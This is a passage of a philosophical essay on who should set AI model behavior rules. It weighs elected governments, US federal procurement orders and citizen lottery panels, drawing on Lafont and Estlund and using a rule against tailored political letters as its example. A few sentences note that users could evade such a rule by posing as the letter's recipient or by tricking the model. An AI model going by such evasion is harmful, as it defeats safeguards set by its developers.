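| Majority | Y | Y | Y | X |

Party X wins by three votes to two, even though on each issue three of the five voters prefer party Y's position. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. It doesn't make the result illegitimate, since three voters preferred X's program as a whole, but X cannot treat its victory as public approval of its position on the persuasion rule or any other particular issue.

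Real voters also care about some issues far more than others. If none of the five voters would change her vote over the persuasion rule, the winning party could set that rule however it liked. So few American voters put even AI data centers first that the threat of being voted out probably gives politicians very little reason to follow public opinion on behavior rules. A voter angry about a rule in its first month may also have to wait years to vote against the politicians responsible.

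Lever answers that critics such as Guerrero generalize from the United States, and that other electoral systems give voters more choice and may treat partisanship differently. That is a good reason to improve elections, but more parties would only partly solve the problem of one vote covering many issues. Christiano (2020), in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, similarly thinks that the arguments against government by lot in an earlier book by Lafont are good but insufficient to show why people should reject it. Landa and Pevnick suggest using lottery panels to give voters and officials better information, without giving the panels' decisions any authority. This would make voters better informed, but each vote would still cover many issues.

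### The American order on ideological neutrality

Elected governments have already made some decisions about the values of AI models. The most direct is President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing accuracy and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favor of dogmas, and the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

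These principles concern a model's values, but the order covers only what the government buys. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. He also let vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing ideological judgments through documents such as a model's specifications. OpenAI could therefore cite its published Model Spec to help show compliance, without an official having approved the text.

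In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told them how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for bias test results and information about the instructions and filters that shape a model's answers. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

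Officials then had trouble turning the principles into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many of the government's purchases, published a first draft in March 2026. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft would have barred a model from refusing requests because of the developer's own discretionary policies. In effect, federal users could have overridden many behavior rules, possibly including the persuasion rule. GSA dropped this provision in June, but it also tightened the neutrality term to require contractors to ensure compliance, not just make commercial efforts toward it.

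The final version, issued on 28 September, also loosens the neutrality requirements. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that it replaces the old principles with a single duty to make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The terms took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, will follow. The executive order remains in force, so agencies must still buy models that follow its principles.

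Voters' influence is hard to find in this sequence. They elected a president, whose budget office instructed the agencies, whose officials wrote the terms. No legislature voted on the principles. The text changed most after companies and civil liberties groups sent in more than 75 comments over the summer. The comments improved the rule, but they came through an open call, which any company could hold. The election added the authority to impose terms on vendors and gave voters someone to hold responsible.

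Early in 2026 the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains that the order followed a dispute in which the Pentagon reportedly demanded access to the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The government was also acting as a customer, and any large customer may refuse to buy a product it dislikes. Few customers have as much leverage, though. Winning an election gives a government the right to decide what its agencies buy, but it is a weaker basis for using those purchases to change the AI behavior rules that everyone else lives with.

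### Other laws and the White House accord

Most other elected governments have regulated how developers manage their models but let the developers choose the models' values. The European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, requires developers to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report major incidents. The Act's voluntary code of practice comes closer to behavior rules, because it asks companies to tell regulators which principles a model should follow and which topics it should refuse, but it lets the companies choose the principles.

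Parts of the Act regulate content. It bans deliberately manipulative AI techniques that distort people's behavior and cause significant harm, a standard that John's letter might or might not meet. It also classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which adds duties on testing, documentation and human oversight that the EU has postponed until December 2027. A company that forbids tailored political messages could argue that its chatbot has no such intended use, so the law gives developers a mild reason to keep the persuasion rule but doesn't require it.

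American states show a similar division. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from January 2027. California's companion chatbot law, also in force since January 2026, goes further in regulating content. It requires operators to have a protocol against producing material that encourages suicide, and to take steps to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors.

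The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the president and the heads of six companies had signed the White House accord of September 2026. They agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and it does not say what values a model should have. The president's signature gives it some public standing, but voters cannot hold the companies to it.

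Legislators have mostly been willing to dictate content where nearly everyone shares the goal, such as preventing suicide or protecting children. The American neutrality order is the main exception, and the officials who had to apply it replaced most of its language with a general duty of accuracy.

### Users who cannot vote

An election gives a government authority over the people who could vote in it and others who live under its laws. A Kenyan user of ChatGPT has no vote in the United States, and an American president is not accountable to her for what federal agencies demand from OpenAI. The terms of a federal contract could still change the answers she gets if it is cheaper to offer everyone the same version of a model. Companies could limit this effect by giving agencies a separate version, and OMB's guidance mentions instructions that customers can add on top of a developer's own.

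The GSA terms, as MeriTalk describes them, require contractors to disclose whether anyone has modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, and to make the greatest possible use of systems developed and operated in the United States. If the European Parliament required a change to how models discuss elections, a developer that made the change to its federal product would have to report it to the US government. Both governments would have electoral authority, but over different people, and they might be setting rules for the same model.

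The most defensible way to divide authority is by territory, with each parliament setting the rules for political messages that its own voters receive. The letter to John would then fall under the law of the place where he votes, wherever the volunteer and the company are. However, a model can't always tell where a letter is going, and a small country has little leverage over a company that could withdraw. Territorial rules also give elected governments no more standing than unelected ones. OpenAI has its models operate within local law, which can include laws against criticizing the ruler.

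### When incumbents write the rules of the contest

The case for elected authority is weakest on the persuasion rule, because the power to remove politicians depends on their challengers being able to reach voters. If the rule makes it harder to vote politicians out, telling the campaign volunteer who objects to it that she can do so is a poor answer.

The American order doesn't settle the persuasion rule, since a user who asks for a partisan letter has solicited the partisanship. The right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" is more troubling. Suppose a civil servant asks a model to summarize a new tariff, and it adds that most economists expect prices to rise. Officials who answer to the president would decide whether that was useful context or ideology. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that the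 phrase could become code for content the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that an administration with a political agenda could also interpret the accuracy requirement broadly. It is too early to know whether officials will use the terms this way, and the terms apply only to models the government buys.

Delaying when rules take effect could make legislators more neutral. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next House election. A similar delay for rules on political messages would stop legislators from changing the rules during their own campaigns. It would not remove their advantage, because most incumbents expect to run again and win.

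Another option is to take the decision away from legislators. British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly to consider its voting system, in which politicians have an obvious stake. Landa and Pevnick think outside groups left that assembly alone partly because electoral reform had no clear winners in advance. Politicians' stake in the persuasion rule is also a reason to keep them from deciding it, but the rule's likely winners are easier to identify, starting with the parties that hold the best data on voters. A panel with real power over the rule should expect those parties to try to influence its members.

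## Lafont's objection that lottery panels bypass the public

Suppose that no party influences the panel, its members are a fair cross-section of the electorate, and they vote to keep the persuasion rule after hearing good evidence. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks that even this panel should not have the power to bind everyone else. Her book *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020) criticizes proposals that promise better decisions by skipping the slow work of persuading the public, and government by lot is one of its main targets. She accepts that citizens must delegate many decisions and sees valuable uses for lottery panels, but she rejects panels that decide in the public's place.

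### From self-government to blind deference

Lafont's case against binding panels has five premises.

1. People govern themselves only if they can see the laws they must obey as their own, or at least as reasonable.
2. To see laws that way, they need some reason to expect them to fit their own interests, values and aims, and a real chance to influence and challenge them.
3. Members of a lottery panel often change their minds as they study an issue and argue about it.
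4. The rest of the public has not gone through that process, so it has no reason to expect the panel's conclusions to fit its own views.
5. A binding panel makes the public obey those conclusions anyway, which Lafont calls blind deference.

If these premises hold, a binding panel is incompatible with self-government, however fair the lottery and however good the decision.

The opening premise requires more than equal power. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, Lafont imagines a country run by many panels with changing members, in which no group dominates any other. She thinks its citizens could still be alienated from their laws, because they couldn't tell whether the laws rested on reasons they could accept. She allows that a law can be legitimate even if it is mistaken or some people disagree with it, provided that people can regard it as reasonable and can keep contesting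 it.

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), her reply to a group of critics, Lafont argues that the reasons for a law must reach everyone, even if a well-informed sample has already weighed them. Scientists can ignore a view they know to be wrong, but citizens who impose a law on other people can't, because those people have an equal right to make the law. In her example, a mother forbids her son to text while driving. She may be certain that he is wrong, but unless she answers the objections he actually has, he can only obey her. By the same reasoning, convincing a hundred panel members that the persuasion rule is wise doesn't justify it to the campaign volunteer, who never heard the arguments.

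The evidence for the third premise is good. Lafont cites a panel on privatizing Japan's pension system, where support for privatization fell from 69 to 35 percent. If the panel began as an accurate sample and nobody outside it changed their minds, a binding vote would have blocked a policy that more than two-thirds of the public still wanted. The shift may well have been an improvement, but it means the panel stopped resembling the public once it knew more than the public did.

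She also expects binding panels to fail in practice. She says deciding this way "won't be democratic and it won't work", because good policies often need people's cooperation, and people cooperate more readily with rules they find reasonable. Cooperation matters for the persuasion rule because the rule is easy to evade. A volunteer who thinks strangers imposed a foolish rule on her can pose as the letter's recipient or switch to an open-weight model.

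### Three senses of "blind"

Some of Lafont's critics took "blind" to mean ignorant or thoughtless, so Lafont later separated three senses of the term.

- **Politically blind deference** means having no reason to expect that someone's decisions will match those you would make yourself, given your values and aims, if you thought about the issue with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way.
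- **Reflectively blind deference** means having no reason of any kind to defer to that person or body.
- **Informationally blind deference** means knowing nothing about the issue.

Lafont objects only to deference that is blind in the political sense. She thinks a voter who knows nothing about interest rates can follow a party that shares her priorities, and that this is compatible with self-government. Someone who defers to a panel because she thinks it is more likely than she is to find the right answer has a reason, so her deference isn't reflectively blind. It is still politically blind, because the right answer might go against everything she values.

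This distinction is a problem for Landemore's proposal that a referendum could authorize government by lot. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge suggested that deference isn't blind if citizens have authorized an institution and can withdraw their authorization. Lafont replies that people can freely choose to defer blindly. By Mansbridge's standard, she says, citizens who authorized a dictator would live in a democracy as long as they could later revoke the decision. The comparison is unfair to a panel that answers one question and then disbands, since its members have no police and no way to stay in office. But it does show that a vote to create the panel doesn't settle what the panel will decide.

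Robert Goodin, another critic, described two people who accept majority decisions. One has read a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule lets each person get her way as often as possible. The other thinks majorities are the most likely to be correct. Lafont agrees that the first person isn't deferring blindly, because that person expects the results to match her own views. Lafont thinks the second person is deferring blindly, even if he cares most about decisions being correct.

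Her reason is that people can't adopt a conclusion as their own without knowing why it is true. She uses the example of editing genes in human embryos. Someone who learns only that a majority approved it doesn't know whether the practice is harmless, or is risky but worth it, so she can't tell what else she should now believe. Similarly, a volunteer who learned only that a panel had kept the persuasion ban wouldn't know whether it did so because tailored messages deceive people, exploit personal data, or favor rich campaigns. The deception argument might also apply to human canvassers, the data argument might justify a ban on selling voter files, and the argument about money might justify an exception for the town council candidate.

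### Are the members "like us"?

Supporters of panels often say that people can trust the members because they are ordinary citizens. Lafont asks how the members are like other citizens, since any two things are alike in some way. She discusses a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, in which people were more willing to accept a panel's decision when they thought its members were like them. But respondents also wanted enough members who shared the trait that mattered for the issue, as well as members from the opposing camp. Lafont concludes that being ordinary isn't enough to make a member someone's representative.

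She and Urbinati base their charge of populism on the same idea. A claim to speak as the people do makes sense only if the people all want the same things. When they are divided, nobody can resemble everyone, so populists treat the majority as the real people. The charge seems too strong for most panels, whose organizers deliberately recruit people who disagree, but it does fit a press release announcing that "the people" have decided when the members voted 60 to 40.

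In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont adds that panel members "represent only themselves". They can say what they like and change their minds freely, and they owe the public no explanation. She considers this freedom harmless when a panel only gives advice, but dangerous when the panel has power. Some panel members feel responsible to the public, but the evidence for this comes mostly from advisory panels, where nobody had much reason to pressure them.

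### What Lafont would let panels do

Lafont wants panels to help the public make up its own mind. She describes three uses.

One use of panels is to contest majority opinion. If most people supported the persuasion rule and a panel rejected it after hearing the evidence, a civil liberties group could use the result to make others think again. Panels can also alert the public when officials are ignoring what it wants, or help voters judge a ballot measure. Finally, they can anticipate new or uncertain issues by setting out the main facts and the best arguments on each side before most people have formed a view. AI behavior rules seem to suit this last use best, since many users don't know that such rules exist.

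In all these cases the panel's reasons matter more than its verdict, and other people have to spread them. For this, Lafont relies on groups that are already trying to change minds through articles, lawsuits, strikes and lobbying. She compares panels to newspapers, which improve public debate even though not everyone can write the articles.

Lafont doesn't object to every panel with power. She praises Ronald van Crombrugge's defense of assemblies that citizens themselves could call to examine a proposal. The proposal would go to parliament only if a majority of the assembly's members backed it. The assembly could therefore block proposals, but citizens would set the agenda and parliament would make the law. The Flemish Parliament voted down a bill for such assemblies, which Lafont takes as a sign that politicians are unwilling to share power.

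Lafont's preferred uses of panels depend on public attention, which panels rarely get. The political theorist Carole Pateman observed in 2012 that the public as a whole did not seem to know much about them. A panel's report on the persuasion rule would have to compete with an election campaign for attention, and the organizations best able to publicize it would include the parties that gain or lose from the rule.

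### Trusting the panel as a proxy

Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren propose that citizens who lack the time to study an issue trust a panel and vote as it recommends. Lafont objects that when a panel is divided, citizens have no more reason to think its majority shares their values than to think its minority does.

This seems wrong for someone who knows nothing about how she differs from other people. Suppose a panel votes 70 to 30 to keep the persuasion rule. If the members are a fair sample, about 70 percent of the public would have reached the same conclusion after the same process, so a person with no other information has about a 70 percent chance of being one of them. Whatever the split, she is more likely to belong to the larger group. Lafont accepted this kind of reasoning when she agreed that the reader of Goodin's mathematical proof wasn't deferring blindly.

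The panel's overall result is a weaker guide for people who know more about themselves, like the farmer who learns how the farmers in Guerrero's water legislature voted. If eight of the ten experienced canvassers on the panel opposed the rule, a volunteer canvasser would learn more from that small sample than from the overall result. Lafont also points out that people care less about how often they get their way than about what they lose when they don't. A 70 percent chance of agreeing with the panel may be good enough for a rule on tailored letters, but not for a rule that threatens someone's basic rights, and some people will see the persuasion rule as a limit on their freedom of speech.

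André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg suggest a compromise they call "semi-blind" deference. A citizen may accept a recommendation without looking further if it confirms her opinion. She should consult other sources and look at the panel's arguments if the recommendation contradicts her opinion, if she is undecided, or if the panel was almost evenly split. Lafont finds this advice sensible and doubts that any of it involves blind deference. She asks what Bächtiger and Goldberg would say about citizens with no opinion who follow the panel without looking further. In a referendum, their votes might raise support for a proposal from 65 to 80 percent, giving its opponents a false picture of how many people had been persuaded.

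That is a drawback, but voters who follow party recommendations also inflate majorities, and campaigners know that many supporters of any measure have not studied it. Lafont would answer that a party's followers at least have reason to think the party shares their aims. The difference between following a party and following a panel therefore depends on whether the party has said anything about its aims on the subject.

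### Panels alongside parliaments

Most supporters of lottery legislatures would also keep an elected chamber. The blog post *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* argues that Lafont's objection therefore misses most of what they propose. The elected chamber would debate whatever the lottery chamber passed, candidates would discuss it in election campaigns, and voters might also be able to veto it in a referendum. This answers the everyday meaning of "blind" better than Lafont's, because people can see a decision coming without any reason to think it will suit them. The elected chamber's veto is a stronger safeguard, but on the persuasion rule it would return the decision to the politicians whose interest in the outcome was the reason for creating a panel.

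In *How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become*, William Talbott, a philosopher at the University of Washington, proposes giving panels power gradually, starting with two kinds of issue. The first is proposals that at least two-thirds of the public supports but Congress has repeatedly failed to pass, such as background checks on all gun sales. The second is important matters that few people notice, such as a tax rule that lets managers of private equity and hedge funds pay 20 percent on much of their income instead of the ordinary top rate of 37 percent. Most Americans want the rich to pay more tax, but few have heard of the rule.

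Talbott expects televised panels to attract a large audience. During the hearings, viewers would follow the members whose opinions were closest to their own and learn which arguments changed those members' minds. After several panels, citizens could judge the results and decide whether to extend the system, so their trust would rest on evidence.

Lafont replies that a panel is a strange way to enact something the public already supports. A referendum would be more reliable, she argues, because the panel's members might change their minds. For issues that few people notice, she asks who would choose the panel's topics, and she objects that Talbott is avoiding the work of informing the public. She also argues that separate bodies could pass laws that don't fit together, a problem Guerrero acknowledges in his own proposal.

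Lafont's reply about popular proposals is convincing, but her reply about neglected ones is less so, because there are far more of them than any public could study. Talbott argues that citizens will end up deferring to somebody on these issues, either to legislators who make deals out of view or to a panel that has heard all sides. A record of past panels could also help with political blindness, even in Lafont's sense, though no such record exists for AI behavior rules. If the volunteer had found over ten years that she could live with most panels' decisions, she would have some reason to expect the same from the next one.

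Talbott also compares panels with courts. Lafont defends judicial review, even though it lets a few unelected judges decide whether a law stands, because litigants can use it to force a public debate about reasons. Even those who lose receive a reasoned judgment that they can use to reopen the argument later. Talbott thinks a panel could be defended the same way. Besides a published report, the volunteer would need a right to challenge the rule and receive an answer to her own objection, perhaps from a later panel. Few panel designs include such a right.

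### Deference to parliaments

Voters already defer to legislators on almost everything. Lafont thinks deferring to a lottery panel is different, because voters choose politicians for their values and programs and so have some reason to expect decisions they would endorse.

That defense is weak for the persuasion rule, because candidates have not campaigned on it and party labels do little to help voters predict AI policy. A voter who leaves the rule to Congress has almost no idea what Congress would do with it, so by Lafont's own test the voter's deference would be close to politically blind. The voter could still write to her representative, join a campaign or support a challenger, options she would not have with a panel that had disbanded. Lafont also thinks people shouldn't have to follow a majority of the whole electorate blindly, so she wants citizens to be able to challenge laws in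 court when they think their basic rights are at stake.

Hubertus Buchstein, one of Lafont's critics, would restrict binding panels to questions on which politicians have a conflict of interest, such as electoral reform. The persuasion rule is one of those questions. Lafont replies that if the decision doesn't need to match the public's will, a few experts could make it faster and more cheaply. If it does, she argues, a panel is no better than a committee, because its members will have changed their minds and the public won't have.

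The dilemma leaves out who would choose the experts. If legislators appointed them, the original conflict of interest would return, and if AI companies did, the companies would have the conflict instead. A lottery solves that problem whether or not the panel's conclusions match public opinion. Lafont concedes this elsewhere in the same article, noting that random selection keeps out the kind of group interest that makes legislators unreliable judges in their own case. Her concession supports a panel as something like an impartial judge, but it doesn't mean the volunteer can regard the rule as her own.

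Christiano similarly finds Lafont's arguments against lottocracy good but insufficient. He ends *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* by considering other responses to the problems that lottocracy is meant to solve. Even if a binding panel falls short of self-government, its opponents still have to offer a better way of dealing with inattentive voters and politicians with conflicts of interest.

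### Is deference to a panel blinder than deference to a company?

For now, the volunteer defers to OpenAI. She has reason to expect its rules on tone or length to match her considered views, because she can change the settings or leave. She has less reason to expect this of the persuasion rule, because the company is also protecting itself from lawsuits and hostile politicians and has no reason to weigh her view of free speech as she would. John, the neighbor, may not be a customer at all. If a panel drawn from their electorate voted 70 to 30 for a rule, each of them could at least say that most people in their position would probably have agreed after hearing the evidence, which neither can say of a text approved by employees.

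The company knows its own systems better than others do, which is a reason to defer to it on what a model can do, but not on the rule as a whole. Lafont argues that governments choose experts for their knowledge, and that this gives the experts no right to impose their values on anyone else. The same applies to a company's engineers when they weigh the volunteer's freedom against John's interests.

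Deferring to a panel is therefore less blind than deferring to a company. Lafont could accept this without changing her mind, since it is easy to be more democratic than a private company. Her argument also starts from coercion, and a company's rule isn't a law. If OpenAI voluntarily adopted a panel's version of the rule, it would be replacing a decision by its own staff, and the public would lose no power it had. The objection would apply fully if a statute required every developer to follow the panel. It would also apply, though less strongly, if a company cited its panel as a reason for legislators not to act on the subject.

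John's position is hard to describe in terms of obedience, because the rule doesn't require him to do anything. In Lafont's view, justice requires people to regulate their dealings with everyone they can't avoid affecting, and democracy requires that those who must obey the regulations can see themselves as their authors. John has a claim under the principle of justice, and so does a voter in another country who receives a tailored letter. The democratic principle would give a say to everyone subject to a law on such letters, including people who want to send them. A panel of likely recipients could protect John and still leave the volunteer with no part in making a rule that restricts her.

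### Does publishing the rules and reasons help?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their behavior rules and much of the reasoning behind them, which removes informational blindness for anyone who reads the documents. Readers can also compare a rule with their own values, as the volunteer can with the example about John. If she agrees with the rule after comparing them, she is no longer deferring blindly on it.

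A user who disagrees with a company's published rules knows what she objects to but has no more power over it than before. Lafont sets two conditions for political actors who use democratic institutions. They must submit their plans to public scrutiny, and they must change what they do in response, even when the result disappoints them. A company that publishes its rules and invites comments meets the first condition, though it publishes them only after it has decided on them. It meets the second only if criticism can change the rules, and users can't easily tell whether it does when the company alone decides which comments matter.

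Panel members may vote the same way for incompatible reasons, and members of the French conventions often struggled to recall why they had changed their minds. Organizers could ask each member to write down her reasons before the vote, then publish them grouped by conclusion and by relevant experience. The volunteer could then read why the canvassers on the panel split. Names should stay off the statements, at least until the vote is over, because a campaign could use them to find and approach wavering members. Publishing the reasons would give outsiders much of what Talbott hopes they would get from following their favorite members on television.

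### Panels and lasting publics

Another criticism would apply even if panels explained themselves perfectly. A panel meets, reports and disbands, while politics goes on. In any lasting democracy, the losers need a reason to keep taking part, usually the prospect of winning later. Parties, unions, churches and campaign groups keep that prospect alive and teach their members to bargain with people they will have to deal with again. Alongside exit and voice, Albert Hirschman described loyalty, which keeps people in an organization while they argue with it. People have little time to develop that loyalty to a panel.

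The philosopher John Dewey thought a public forms when people notice they share a problem and organize to deal with it. On this view, researchers who want AI to serve democracy should pay less attention to briefly convened samples of the population and more to the groups that form around particular problems, and to how AI might strengthen or weaken those groups.

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a group of this kind that formed around an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate and then had to make room for patients and donors' families. They disagreed about what was fair, and reaching a compromise took about a decade. Not everyone liked the result, but most of those involved could accept it. They had also argued long enough to understand the reasons for it, which is roughly what Lafont thinks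 people need before they can regard a rule as their own.

The kidney case resembles behavior rules in that a technical system contained a value judgment that outsiders learned to question. But kidney patients could organize because they knew they were patients, had an urgent interest in the algorithm, and kept that interest for years. Campaign consultants, digital rights groups and political parties could form a lasting public around the persuasion rule fairly easily. The people who receive tailored letters probably could not, since many will never learn that a model wrote the letter, and each has only a small stake in any one message. A decade is also far too long for a text that its owner revises several times a year.

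A lottery can find people like John without waiting for them to organize, which lasting publics do badly, but it can't keep them involved after the panel finishes its report. When the company next changes the rule, the former panel members will have gone back to their jobs, while the consultants will still be paying attention.

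## Whether a panel's advice can justify a binding rule

A lottery panel's recommendations take effect only if somebody adopts them. A well-run panel might recommend keeping the persuasion rule, with an exception for letters to elected officials. Whether that recommendation should bind anyone depends on who would have to follow it. A company, its competitors and its users could each demand a different justification.

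### Who has to follow the rule

OpenAI could bind itself by writing into its charter that it will adopt the panel's wording unless a large majority of directors votes to reject it, or by signing a contract with an outside body that could sue if OpenAI broke its promise. A promise in a blog post would not be enough, because the company could withdraw it after seeing the panel's answer. This kind of binding depends mostly on the company's own consent. The philosopher David Estlund (2007) points out in *Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Similarly, a panel could have a right to direct OpenAI because the company's directors and shareholders gave it one, but it would have no such right over a competitor that never agreed.

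A legislature could bind every developer by law. If legislators copy the panel's text into a statute, they make the decision and the panel only advises. If the statute requires developers to follow whatever the panel concludes, the panel has power over them. Either way, developers who object will have to obey or pay fines, so the law needs a justification beyond their consent. It needs both authority and legitimacy, which Estlund distinguishes. Authority is the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. Legitimacy, in his narrower use of the word, means that the state may rightly issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them.

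The campaign volunteer is in a different position, because the persuasion rule doesn't require her to do anything. It is milder than a law because she can still write the letter herself. But someone who thinks a law is unjust can break it openly and accept the penalty, while she can only get past the model's rule by tricking it. OpenAI therefore owes her a good reason for the limit, but doesn't have to show that she has a duty to obey. The more developers adopt the same rule, the fewer alternatives she has and the better the reason must be.

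### The argument from an informed public

One argument for giving panels more than an advisory role starts from deliberative polling, which James Fishkin of Stanford University originated. In the version Fishkin (2018) describes, a random sample of people read a balanced briefing prepared by a committee with different views on the issue, question competing experts and deliberate. Organizers ask them the same questions before and after. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes in opinion "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people could become more informed and engaged. *Considered Opinions*, an article on deliberative polling in Britain, describes the aim similarly. Supporters of lottery panels can make the same claim for them, although these panels usually write a joint report instead of filling in questionnaires.

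That is a claim about measuring opinion. To justify a binding rule, an advocate has to build on it:

1. A well-run panel shows what the public would think if it were well informed.
2. What the public would think if well informed has authority over what it thinks now.
3. A rule that follows the panel's conclusion may therefore bind everyone.

### Would another panel agree?

A panel is a sample, so its majority can differ from the majority of an equally informed public. Suppose 55 percent of the public would back the persuasion rule after hearing the evidence, and organizers draw 100 members by simple lottery. The number of supporters on the panel would average 55, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. About 5 percent of panels would tie and about 13 percent would have a majority against the rule, so the rule would fail to win a majority about 18 percent of the time.

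If OpenAI and a consumer group each convened such a panel, the panels would disagree on whether to back the rule about 30 percent of the time (2 × 0.18 × 0.82), even if both were run properly. The risk of disagreement depends heavily on how divided the informed public would be.

| Informed public's support for the rule | Chance that a panel of 100 gives it no majority | Chance that two panels disagree |
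|---|---|---|
| 52% | 38% | 47% |
| 55% | 18% | 30% |
| 60% | 3% | 5% |

These figures assume that the members' opinions are independent. Quotas could reduce the variation if they cover traits that predict opinion, such as past vote. But members of a real panel hear the same witnesses and influence one another, so one persuasive speaker could move many votes. If one panel heard mainly from campaign lawyers and the other from psychologists, they could disagree even when the informed public leaned clearly one way.

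A larger panel would help. If 55 percent of the informed public backed a rule, a panel of 1,000 would fail to give it a majority less than once in a thousand draws. Organizers could also keep a panel of 100 and require a clear majority, such as 60 votes. If only 45 percent of the informed public backed a rule, a simple majority of that panel would still endorse it about 13 percent of the time, and the higher threshold would cut that to about one in 500. But a rule with 55 percent support would reach 60 votes only about 18 percent of the time, so someone must decide in advance what happens when the panel falls short. If OpenAI's existing text stays in force, the higher threshold leaves most close questions to OpenAI.

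### Why informed opinion doesn't settle the matter

Even if the panel measured informed opinion perfectly, that would give the 45 percent who would still reject the rule no reason to accept it. Majority rule might give them one, but the public hasn't voted.

For the other 55 percent, the agreement is only hypothetical. The volunteer might have come to support the rule if she had spent four weekends studying it, but she hasn't done that and hasn't agreed. A shop can't charge a customer for a coat just because it correctly predicts she would buy it if she tried it on. Estlund makes a related point against John Locke, who thought people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits. Estlund argues that the purpose of requiring consent is to let people decide whether to come under an authority, and nobody can decide that without realizing it.

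The claim that informed opinion outranks present opinion would also justify letting a panel overturn an election whenever its members, after a month of study, preferred the losing candidate. Few supporters of panels would want that. They would more likely say that voters should hear the panel's conclusions before voting.

The case for relying on a panel is stronger for AI behavior rules than for elections, because many people have no opinion about the rules for a panel to override. The panel's conclusion may be the best available evidence of where public opinion would settle, which is a good reason for a company or a legislature to give it weight. But it doesn't give them permission to impose a rule, because people who have never thought about a question haven't asked others to answer it for them.

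Estlund himself thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes create a duty. In his example, someone who has lately given you a lot of help needs you to clean his garage under his direction. Estlund argues that if it would be wrong to refuse, you have a duty to do as he asks even if you do refuse, although he still can't force you. He calls this normative consent, and uses it to explain why trial juries and democratic governments have authority over people who never agreed to them. He reasons that a world without public criminal justice would be a humanitarian disaster, so anyone offered the chance to commit to a system that provides it would be wrong to refuse.

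A panel's vote is evidence of what the volunteer would agree to, but normative consent depends on what she ought to agree to. An advocate would have to show that she would be wrong to reject a panel's authority over tailored letters. That is hard to show when parliaments and campaign law already exist and reasonable people doubt that there should be a common rule at all. It would be easier where having no common rule is dangerous, such as for help with nerve agents, but a panel of amateurs has the least to contribute there.

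### Being right and being in charge

A supporter might argue, without appealing to consent, that an informed panel is more likely to be right than an inattentive public. Estlund calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others what governments should do, but objects that others can reasonably doubt who those people are. If true beliefs gave someone a right to rule, followers of the true religion, whichever it is, could rule everyone who mistakenly doubted it.

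The economist Bryan Caplan challenged Estlund in an online debate, arguing that majorities boss people too. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question was not rhetorical, since some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" is not a satisfactory answer. Caplan responded in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that, when that answer is true, it seems much more satisfactory than "because there are more of us". Estlund thinks a claim to authority must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Qualified views exclude those of people who are crazy or vicious, or who just want to dominate others, but include many mistaken ones. Caplan thinks this comes close to a circular defense of democracy. The charge has some force, because Estlund's argument depends heavily on which views qualify, and he leaves the list of exclusions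 open.

A lottery panel does better on Estlund's test than a committee of experts would, because selecting it doesn't require anyone to agree that a particular class of people is wiser. But if its members claim authority because they have studied the subject, they are claiming a kind of expertise. The volunteer can reasonably doubt that expertise, for example because she thinks the organizers chose the wrong witnesses.

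Estlund uses the trial jury to show how a decision can have authority even though it may be wrong. A jailer who privately thinks a verdict is wrong must still keep the prisoner, partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials better than chance at finding the truth. Fairness alone wouldn't create this duty, because a coin toss also treats everyone equally, yet few people would think it a good enough reason to obey a law. Likewise, choosing a panel by fair lottery gives its decisions little authority unless its members decide better than chance.

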